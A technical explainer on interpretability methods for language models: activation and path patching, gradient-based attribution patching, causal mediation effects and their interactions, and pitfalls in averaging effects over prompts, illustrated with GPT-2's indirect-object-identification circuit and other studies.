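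Restoring several layers together also made the peak more pronounced. With noise and windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately. A peak in such a plot therefore describes a group of layers and may overstate the effect of any one layer.

On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They corrupted only the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing the token, and the two methods led to different sets of detected heads. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm performance, which was anomalous because this head helps the model notice that "John" has occurred before.

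Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise was breaking the mechanism under study, so they checked where the name movers attended. On clean prompts, these heads' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the pattern stayed the same with the names reversed. Under noise, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04), but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

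The metric mattered too. Measuring effects by probability can hide a component that works against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run with token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022 and fell short of the −0.027 threshold for detecting a harmful head, but it was easy to detect by logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither of the two negative name movers by probability.

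The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that promotes names in general. Zhang and Nanda recommended it for this reason, and they also recommended token replacement where possible. They found a third metric reasonable, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's full output distribution is from that of the clean run.

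Later work has supported their doubts about noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers have largely stopped using noise, partly because the results are sensitive to the amount added. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption.

Using natural, closely matched prompts can cause patching to miss relevant components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of noising them. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, the size of the published circuit. When it used three new names, induction head 5.5 ranked second. This is probably because a prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so much of what these heads detect is present in both runs. Zhang and Nanda had also found that results depended on the choice of corruption.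 Their tests missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. They therefore also advised trying several corruptions.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

A patch to a head can change the answer directly, through the head's own share of the logits, and indirectly, through the later components that read its output. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, explain how to measure the two parts separately:

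- For the total effect, replace the head's output and let all later components recompute.
- For the direct effect, run the model unchanged. At the very end, subtract the head's output from the residual stream and add the replacement.
- For the indirect effect, replace the head's output and let the later components respond. At the very end, subtract the replacement and add the original output back.

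Let h be the head's original output, h′ its replacement, and D(h) the sum of what all later components write when the head's output is h. If w is the direction in the final stream that determines the logit difference, then

total effect = w·(h − h′) + w·[D(h) − D(h′)]

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. They add up exactly to the total effect if we treat the final rescaling of the stream as fixed. They may not if the outcome is a probability or the model's prediction error, because these depend nonlinearly on the logits. A name mover's effect is mostly direct, while an S-inhibition head's is mostly indirect. The two effects can also have opposite signs, so a head with a large direct effect can have a small total effect.

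Causal mediation analysis uses "indirect" in a second sense. There, the natural indirect effect is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through a chosen component. It includes the component's effect on the output by either route, so a head's natural indirect effect corresponds to its total effect in the list above.

Gould and colleagues used these measures on a head in the model Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They removed the head while the model ran on ordinary text and recorded where the prediction error rose. The table shows the share of the total rise that came from places where the head was producing the next item in a sequence like these.

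| Effect removed | Head set to its mean | Head given values from other texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 38% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

The results are similar for both replacement values but differ between the direct and indirect routes. Succession accounts for a large share of the head's direct effect and a small share of its indirect effect through later components. These shares do not show how large the indirect effect is compared with the direct one.

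### Patching a single path

In ordinary patching, a change to one component's output can affect every later component. Path patching passes the change from that component, the sender, directly to only one later component, the receiver. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take the receiver's input from the clean run, subtract the sender's clean output and add its corrupted output. She runs the receiver on this altered input, then reruns the clean prompt with only the receiver's output replaced by the result. A head's direct effect is the special case in which the receiver is the final conversion into logits.

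Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that path patching can tell apart. In the first, component A affects the output C only through component B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A and B one at a time gives the same results for both arrangements, but patching the direct path from A to C has an effect only in the second. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda's own sweeps recovered only part of that circuit, and they concluded that both path patching and extensive manual inspection had been necessary to find it.

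The number of paths grows quickly. Even GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and each pair needs its own patch.

### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using an approximation. The gradient of a metric gives, for each number in an activation, how fast the metric changes as that number changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train networks, provides the gradient for every component at once. If a is a component's activation, the estimated effect of noising it is

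change in metric ≈ (a corrupted − a clean) · gradient of the metric at a clean

A negative result predicts a drop. For denoising, the researcher swaps the two activations and takes the gradient in the corrupted run.

Nanda introduced the technique under this name in *Attribution Patching*. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. He estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching when measuring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. This speedup is necessary for large models because they have so many components to measure. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

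The formula assumes that the model responds linearly to the patch. Nanda found this a decent approximation for small activations, such as the output of one head, but a bad one for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues use it to rank components by estimated effect, then measure their actual effects by patching them in that order. This second step corrects overestimates, so the serious errors are false negatives, which are components with a large effect but an estimate near zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these errors.

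The first is saturated attention. A head computes a score for each position and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. With two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the scores. If s is 8 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the curve is nearly flat at s = 8, with a slope of 0.00034. Multiplying this slope by the change in s, −10, gives a predicted fall of only 0.003, about 260 times too small.

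The other cause is cancellation between the direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 5%, giving −1.995, the estimated total is 0.005, which is 20 times too small.

AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, addresses each problem. To deal with saturation, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. In the example above, the formula would then start from the true fall of 0.88. Doing this for all the attention inputs in the model takes less compute in total than two additional forward passes.

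To deal with cancellation, they use a method they call GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the head in the example belongs to a 12-layer model and its indirect effect passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.005 as before. The combined estimate is 2.05/11, or about 0.19. This is still inaccurate, but it is large enough for the head to go on to exact patching.

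Kramár and colleagues tested the repairs on the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. Many of the false negatives were inputs to attention where the attention weights changed a lot, as the saturation account predicts, and the first repair produced most of the improvement for the attention components. They checked the second account on three neurons that GradDrop had recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it needs a different explanation, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

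### The shortcut in two robot models

The shortcut can work much better in one model than in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, preprint, October 2026) compares the shortcut with exact patching in two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each model receives camera images and a written instruction, and a module called the action expert generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instruction in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, turning "left" into "right", or deleting the text. They then used the plain formula and 10,000 recorded steps of simulated tasks to estimate the effect of restoring the attention output in each layer of the action expert. They also patched some of the layers exactly.

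| Model | Correlation of estimated and exact effects | Correlation of their ranks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For GR00T N1.7, the shortcut was almost as informative as exact patching. For π0.5, its estimates had no significant correlation with the exact effects (correlation 0.089, p = 0.49), and some of the worst estimates had the wrong sign. The metric is the error in the predicted movement, so a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation reduced that error. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, the exact effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35, while the estimates were slightly positive and no larger than 0.0013.

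Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses build up over the later layers, possibly with a threshold or saturation that only reversed directions trigger. They did not test this, and it does not explain the whole failure, because the correlation stayed just as low without the reversed directions. The models also differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison which feature of π0.5 is responsible.

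For a model like π0.5, exact patching of the top-ranked components is not enough, because the ranking is unreliable and the important components may be far down the list. Kramár and colleagues check for missed components by setting aside those with high estimates, patching random groups of the rest exactly, and using the results to put a statistical limit on how large an effect the shortcut could have missed.

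## Causal mediation and the interaction between components

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small had a large effect in denoising and a small one in noising. Causal mediation analysis explains how both results can be right. This branch of statistics splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug acts partly through the aspirin and partly without it.

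### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models with a study of gender bias. Their treatment is a one-word change to the prompt, and their mediator is a component of the model. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

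To measure how much of the effect passes through a particular neuron, they ran the model in two mixed states. For the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to its value for "man".

Vig et al. (2020) studied neurons using 2,873 sentences, made by inserting 169 professions into 17 templates. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the stereotypical continuation is "was caring" and the alternative is "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" as the treatment and intervened on the heads' attention weights. The average total effect on the profession sentences was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training.

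In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, because most heads contributed little and many had effects in the opposite direction. The sum of the heads' separate indirect effects was close to their joint effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on model size.

In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, but intervening on all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects.

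Much of this gap could come from the outcome measure. Independent contributions add in a logit difference but multiply in a ratio of probabilities. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each raise the ratio by 0.474%, regardless of the others. Their separate effects sum to 4.74, but together they multiply the ratio by about 113, which is a relative effect of 112. These neurons would not interact at all if the outcome were measured by logit difference. The calculation shows that a gap of this size is possible without synergy, but it does not rule synergy out, because real neurons are less uniform and neurons in successive layers partly carry the same information. When the effects are small, as they were for the heads, adding and multiplying give nearly the same result.

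### Four runs and four effects

Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the component's values on them. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the model's outputs on the two prompts without any intervention. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt with the component set to M(a′), and Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted prompt with the component set to M(a). These four numbers define all the effects.

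Papers name these effects differently. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl in using "natural indirect effect" for what a denoising run measures. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses their definition to find neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same name for what a noising run measures, and notes that the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland had separate names for the two quantities in 1992. Here, natural indirect effect (NIE) always means the effect measured by noising, and pure indirect effect (PIE) means the effect measured by denoising.

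| Effect | Definition | Names elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIE | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | NIE in Ban and colleagues; "total indirect effect" in Robins and Greenland |
| PIE | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | NIE in Pearl, Vig and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | "Natural direct effect" in Vig and colleagues and Ban and colleagues |
| Interaction effect (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | "Mediated interaction" in Vaidvanathan and colleagues |

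"Direct" has its mediation meaning in this table: the PDE is the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the component.

Subtracting the second row from the first gives

NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′) = INT

and adding the first and third rows gives

NIE + PDE = Y(a) − Y(a′) = total effect

Therefore NIE = PIE + INT, and the total effect is PIE + PDE + INT. INT measures how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model is clean than when it is corrupted. Grouping the four terms differently shows that INT also measures how much more the bypass contributes when the component is clean than when it is corrupted. INT is symmetric between the component and the bypass, so dividing it between them requires a further convention.

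Head 9.9 has an NIE of 0.294 and a PIE of 2.575, so its INT is −2.281. The total effect follows from another experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, in which they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their corrupted values and the logit difference fell by 3.68. This should equal the total effect, because both prompts end with the same token and only attention heads can bring information about the names to its position. The PDE is then 3.68 − 0.294 = 3.386, and the three parts add up:

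2.575 + 3.386 − 2.281 = 3.680

So the head alone can produce most of the effect, and the bypass alone can produce nearly all of it. The noising and denoising runs swap the same two vectors, so the head's own contribution to the logits changes by the same amount in both, apart from the final rescaling. The whole interaction must therefore come from later components and the rescaling.

Vig and colleagues reported that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect for attention heads. In the terms used here, they added PDE and PIE, so INT was small. They checked this by comparing NIE with PIE for every head and sentence in the pronoun data. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0, which suggests little interaction on average. But R² was only 0.78, so interactions could still be considerable on individual sentences.

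### AND and OR

AND and OR gates show the extremes. Suppose the component M and the bypass B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Gate | Corrupted run | Denoising run | Noising run | Clean run | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
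| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A researcher who uses only denoising would conclude that neither input of the AND gate matters, and one who uses only noising would conclude the same about the OR gate. Each input of the AND gate has an NIE of 1, so the two NIEs add up to twice the total effect and can't be read as shares of it.

Both gates are special cases of a formula that adds a product term to the two-term model Y = βM + γB:

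Y = βM + γB + θMB

Raising M by one unit now raises Y by β + θB, so the component's effect depends on the bypass. Working through the four runs gives

INT = θ · (change in M) · (change in B)

For AND, β and γ are 0 and θ is 1. For OR, β and γ are 1 and θ is −1. Without the product term, INT is zero and noising and denoising agree.

### Why a transformer has interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream gives every component of a transformer a bypass. The stream continues past each head unchanged, and the other heads in the layer also add to it. Information about the repeated name in an IOI prompt can therefore reach the output both through a head and around it, and any later nonlinear step can combine the two.

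They also derive how large the interaction can be. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B the same difference for the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the logit difference. The four runs correspond to four points in activation space, the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

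|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It corresponds to θ in the product formula. INT is zero if the component or the bypass does not change between the prompts, or if Ψ is linear in the region between them.

The sign of INT can depend on where the corrupted run lies on a curve. Suppose the output is the attention weight from the saturation example, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the component under study and the bypass each add 4 to the score s.

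| s in the corrupted run | PIE | NIE | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −8 | 0.018 | 0.482 | 0.464 |
| −4 | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.482 | 0.018 | −0.464 |

The component makes the same contribution to the score in every row, but it resembles an input to an AND gate in the top row and an input to an OR gate in the bottom row. In the middle row, the curve bends upwards on one half of the path and downwards on the other, so INT is zero even though the function is far from linear.

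Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the prediction about distance on six heads of the IOI circuit. They moved each head's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and found that the magnitude of INT grew in proportion to the distance. INT became more negative for head 9.9 and more positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6.

INT was very small in models made with Tracr, a tool that converts hand-written programs into transformer weights. Some benchmarks for interpretability methods use such models, so a method that performs well on them may still have trouble with interactions in trained models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that INT is small because these models are piecewise linear. This explanation is incomplete, because INT is guaranteed to be zero only if all four runs fall on the same linear piece. For example, the function max(0, M + B − 1) is piecewise linear, but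 it computes AND on inputs of 0 and 1, so M and B interact.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers usually use effects to rank components, so a difference between NIE and PIE would be harmless if it were the same for every component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore used exact patching to measure both effects for the attention heads of small models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B). They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means that the rankings are identical.

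| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | Subject changes from singular to plural or back | 0.989 |
| IOI | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered word changes | 0.826 |
| Greater-Than | Last two digits of the starting year become 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | Three new names | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The rankings agree best when the two prompts are most alike, as the bound on INT suggests they should. Comparing the two IOI rows is the most informative, because only the corrupted prompt differs between them.

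Finlayson and colleagues used PIE to study subject-verb agreement in GPT-2. They found that when a verb directly follows its subject, the effects of neurons keep growing towards the last layers. When even a single adverb separates the two, the effects peak at the input embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero. Judging by the first row, NIE would probably have shown a similar pattern, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads rather than neurons.

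For gender bias, the agreement is lower than one might expect, given that Vig and colleagues found nearly additive effects. Small interactions can still change the ranking of heads with similar effects.

### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a good test because Wang and colleagues worked out its heads' roles by other means, including group knockouts that revealed the backup heads. The table shows nine of the circuit's 26 heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured their effects on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three new names in the corrupted prompt. Ranks run from 1 (most positive effect) to 144 (most negative).

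| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT | PIE rank | NIE rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
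| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

NIE gives low ranks to heads that write the answer. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE but between 15 and 128 by NIE. Head 9.6 has the second-highest PIE in the model, yet noising it slightly improves the model's performance on the task, so a researcher who relied on noising would classify this name mover as harmful. Such reversals also occur in medicine. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older people.

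PIE misses most of the heads further upstream. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE. In a prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol, restoring these heads' signal about the repeated name can at most redirect the name movers' attention among those three names. This can hardly change the score of "Mary" relative to "John", however important the heads are on the clean prompt.

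The top 26 heads ranked by NIE include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 ranked by PIE include 14. Together the two lists include 23. The other three have large negative effects on both measures, so a researcher could find them at the bottom of either ranking. The combined list also includes at least 12 heads from outside the circuit, which she would have to examine by other means.

### Patching several components at once

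The components that a researcher patches also interact with each other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two components as the effect of ablating both, minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216, so each MLP matters more when the other is ablated, which suggests that they partly do the same job.

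A negative cross-interaction means that each component matters less once the other is gone, as happens when one relies on the other's output. The four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads upstream of them form 36 pairs, all with negative cross-interactions, the lowest being −0.503. INT has the opposite sign. For example, two inputs to an AND gate have a cross-interaction of −1, because removing the second input does no further damage, but each has an INT of +1.

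With more than two components, every group of them has its own term, so the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million terms. The heads' separate NIEs add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together lowered the logit difference by 4.75.

That is still more than the 3.68 that resulted from ablating all 144 heads. The same order held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, so the averages are not hiding a few odd cases. The explanation is that the other 118 heads change their contribution. While the circuit is intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is gone, ablating them raises it by 1.08, so they are now favouring the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52, and

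4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

which matches the measured 3.68 up to rounding. Ablating every head takes the model back to the corrupted level, where it should have no preference between "Mary" and "John". Ablating only the circuit leaves 118 heads that still read a prompt in which "John" appears twice, and this may be why they favour "John".

### Whether to remove the interaction

Researchers can bring NIE and PIE closer together by removing or shrinking INT, the difference between them, but this can hide components that matter. Switching from noising to denoising removes INT for a single component, but in the IOI circuit it hides most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks INT. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, NIE and PIE nearly agree, but the resulting ranking misses the induction heads, because the interaction was the main evidence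 that they matter.

A different definition of the effects can make them add up exactly. Ban and colleagues studied whether language models notice that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" need not imply that Mia pushed a rock alone. Their outcome is the odds that the model rejects the inference, and they replace one kind of verb phrase with the other. With Y now standing for these odds, they define

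total effect = log [Y(a) / Y(a′)]

NIE = log [Y(a) / Y(a, M(a′))]

direct effect = log [Y(a, M(a′)) / Y(a′)]

The last two add up to the first because Y(a, M(a′)) cancels. Ban and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage over the definitions of Vig and colleagues, whose direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in a linear model. The advantage comes from pairing NIE with PDE, not from the logarithm, and their sum equals the total effect for logit differences too. The interaction is still present, as part of NIE.

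In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average total effect was 0.856, and one neuron had a natural indirect effect (NIE) of 0.6735. That is 79% of the total, but it is not necessarily the neuron's share of the effect. If the neuron works like an input to an AND gate, other neurons could also have effects close to the total, and the shares would then add up to far more than 100%.

Patching whole groups of components captures the interactions within each group, but researchers have to choose which groups to patch because there are too many to try them all. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep INT and report it as a diagnostic. Computing INT requires patching every component in both directions, which for the heads of GPT-2 small means 288 patched runs per pair of prompts instead of 144. A large INT indicates that a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest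 of the model. The sign of INT gives some indication of the component's role, since it was negative for the name movers and positive for the heads that detect the repeated name.

The sign of INT can be misleading, though. One would expect a backup head to have a negative INT, because it matters more when the name movers are absent. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) do have a negative INT, but their effects hardly changed when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers (the cross-interactions were at most 0.02), so something else in the model must be responsible for their INT. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.074, yet its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

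A positive INT is also ambiguous, because it occurs both in the heads that detect the repeated name and in the negative name movers, and these two groups relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the detecting heads less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. The NIE of head 10.7, a negative name mover, changes from −1.25 to −0.62.

A component's effect can be unstable even when its INT is near zero. For backup head 11.2, INT is 0.002, and both NIE and PIE are about −0.36, so noising and denoising both indicate that the head is harmful. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, its NIE changed to +0.24. INT compares the head's effect in only two states of the rest of the model, entirely clean and entirely corrupted, and the head's role changed in a state between them.

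All these figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but the effects differ widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

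## Averaging effects over prompts

When effects vary this much between prompts, their average depends heavily on which prompts a researcher chooses. An ATE is also defined by the metric, the two component states being compared, and the state of the rest of the model. Head 9.9, for example, had a much larger average effect when the rest of the model was corrupted than when it was clean.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives a fully specified example. The model has to infer a rule from examples such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", where the answer is "Dirty". The corrupted prompts break the rule ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?"). The researchers replace one head's output in the corrupted run with its mean output from clean runs and measure how much the probability of "Dirty" rises. They average this rise over the corrupted prompts from all their datasets, in every input format.

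*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports two easily confused scores for attention heads. One estimates the effect of restoring a single head to its clean mean in a corrupted run. The other is the effect of setting a growing group of heads to zero in clean runs. The study measures them separately because the first doesn't predict the second, since the head's states and the rest of the model both differ between the two interventions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds that patching heads inside the full model doesn't prove they could produce the behaviour without the other components.

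The choice of metric also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. If the model was undecided between the two tokens, the right token's share of their combined probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If that share was already 0.99, it rises only to 0.996. Prompts where the model was undecided therefore dominate an average of probabilities, while an average of logit differences weights all prompts equally.

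### Comparing each prompt with itself

A researcher could estimate an ATE as in a medical trial, by ablating the component on one group of prompts and leaving it alone on another. But she can run every prompt both ways, and this makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, and the difference between the two runs of the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts in each group, or 100 prompts run both ways, the standard errors are

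separate groups: √(3²/100 + 3²/100) = 0.42

paired runs: 0.5/√100 = 0.05

With separate groups, she would need 7,200 prompts in each to match the paired estimate.

Pairing helps because most of the variation comes from the prompts. Some sentences favour the right name more strongly than others in both runs, and subtracting one output from the other cancels this shared variation. In the example, the two outputs have a correlation of about 0.99. If the intervention scrambled the output enough to reduce the correlation to zero, the differences would have a standard deviation of 4.2 and pairing would not help.

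A small standard error means only that a researcher has estimated the average effect precisely. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compute their 95% confidence intervals as the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √1000. For a head with a mean effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.12. But if the effects followed a normal distribution, the head would have a negative effect on 37% of prompts.

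The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when many of them share a template. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 15 templates, and differences between templates account for a fifth of the variance in the effect. The average is then about as precise as one from 70 independent prompts. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts would give a more realistic interval, although 15 is a small number to resample from.

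### Effects that cancel in the average

Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 0.5 on 80% of prompts and lowers it by 2.0 on the other 20%. Then

ATE = 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · (−2.0) = 0

mean absolute effect = 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 2.0 = 0.8

The component changes the output on every prompt, but its ATE is zero.

The average effect within a subgroup is called a conditional average treatment effect. Here it is +0.5 for one group and −2.0 for the other, and the ATE is their average weighted by group size. If the groups were equally large, the ATE would be −0.75, although the component would work as before.

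A researcher can find the subgroups without guessing them in advance. She has both outcomes for every prompt, so she can plot the individual effects, see that they form two clusters, and read the prompts in each cluster to find out how they differ.

An average can also make an effect look more general than it is. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* explains that if an intervention has the expected effect on one dataset and no effect on another, the average over the combined dataset will still support the hypothesis.

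The note's first case, from the IOI task, is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature seemed important on the IOI prompts as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the "BABA" variant, where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). When "Mary" comes before "John" in the opening clause, the model must rely on something else.

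The second case is about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the researchers steered more strongly, but individual responses varied widely and a significant fraction moved in the opposite direction. That fraction may matter more than the average to someone who wants to control a model.

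The note recommends reporting the variance of the effect along with its mean. It also warns against testing one explanation of the variance after another until one fits. If a researcher splits her prompts in 20 unrelated ways and tests each at the 5% level, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists. She can avoid this by looking for subgroups in one half of the prompts and testing them in the other.

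### A score based on squared effects

Squaring the effects before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use a score modelled on Sobol indices, a standard way of dividing the variation in a system's output among its inputs:

S = mean of (Y clean − Y after intervention)² / (2 · variance of Y clean)

If the intervention replaced the output with an unrelated value from the same distribution, the mean squared effect would be twice the output's variance, and S would be 1. In the example where the ATE was zero, the mean squared effect is 1, so with an output standard deviation of 3, S is 1/18, or about 0.06.

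The mean squared effect equals the square of the average treatment effect (ATE) plus the variance of the effect across prompts. A component that always raises the output by 1 therefore has the same mean squared effect as one that raises it by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. A researcher also needs the ATE to tell them apart.

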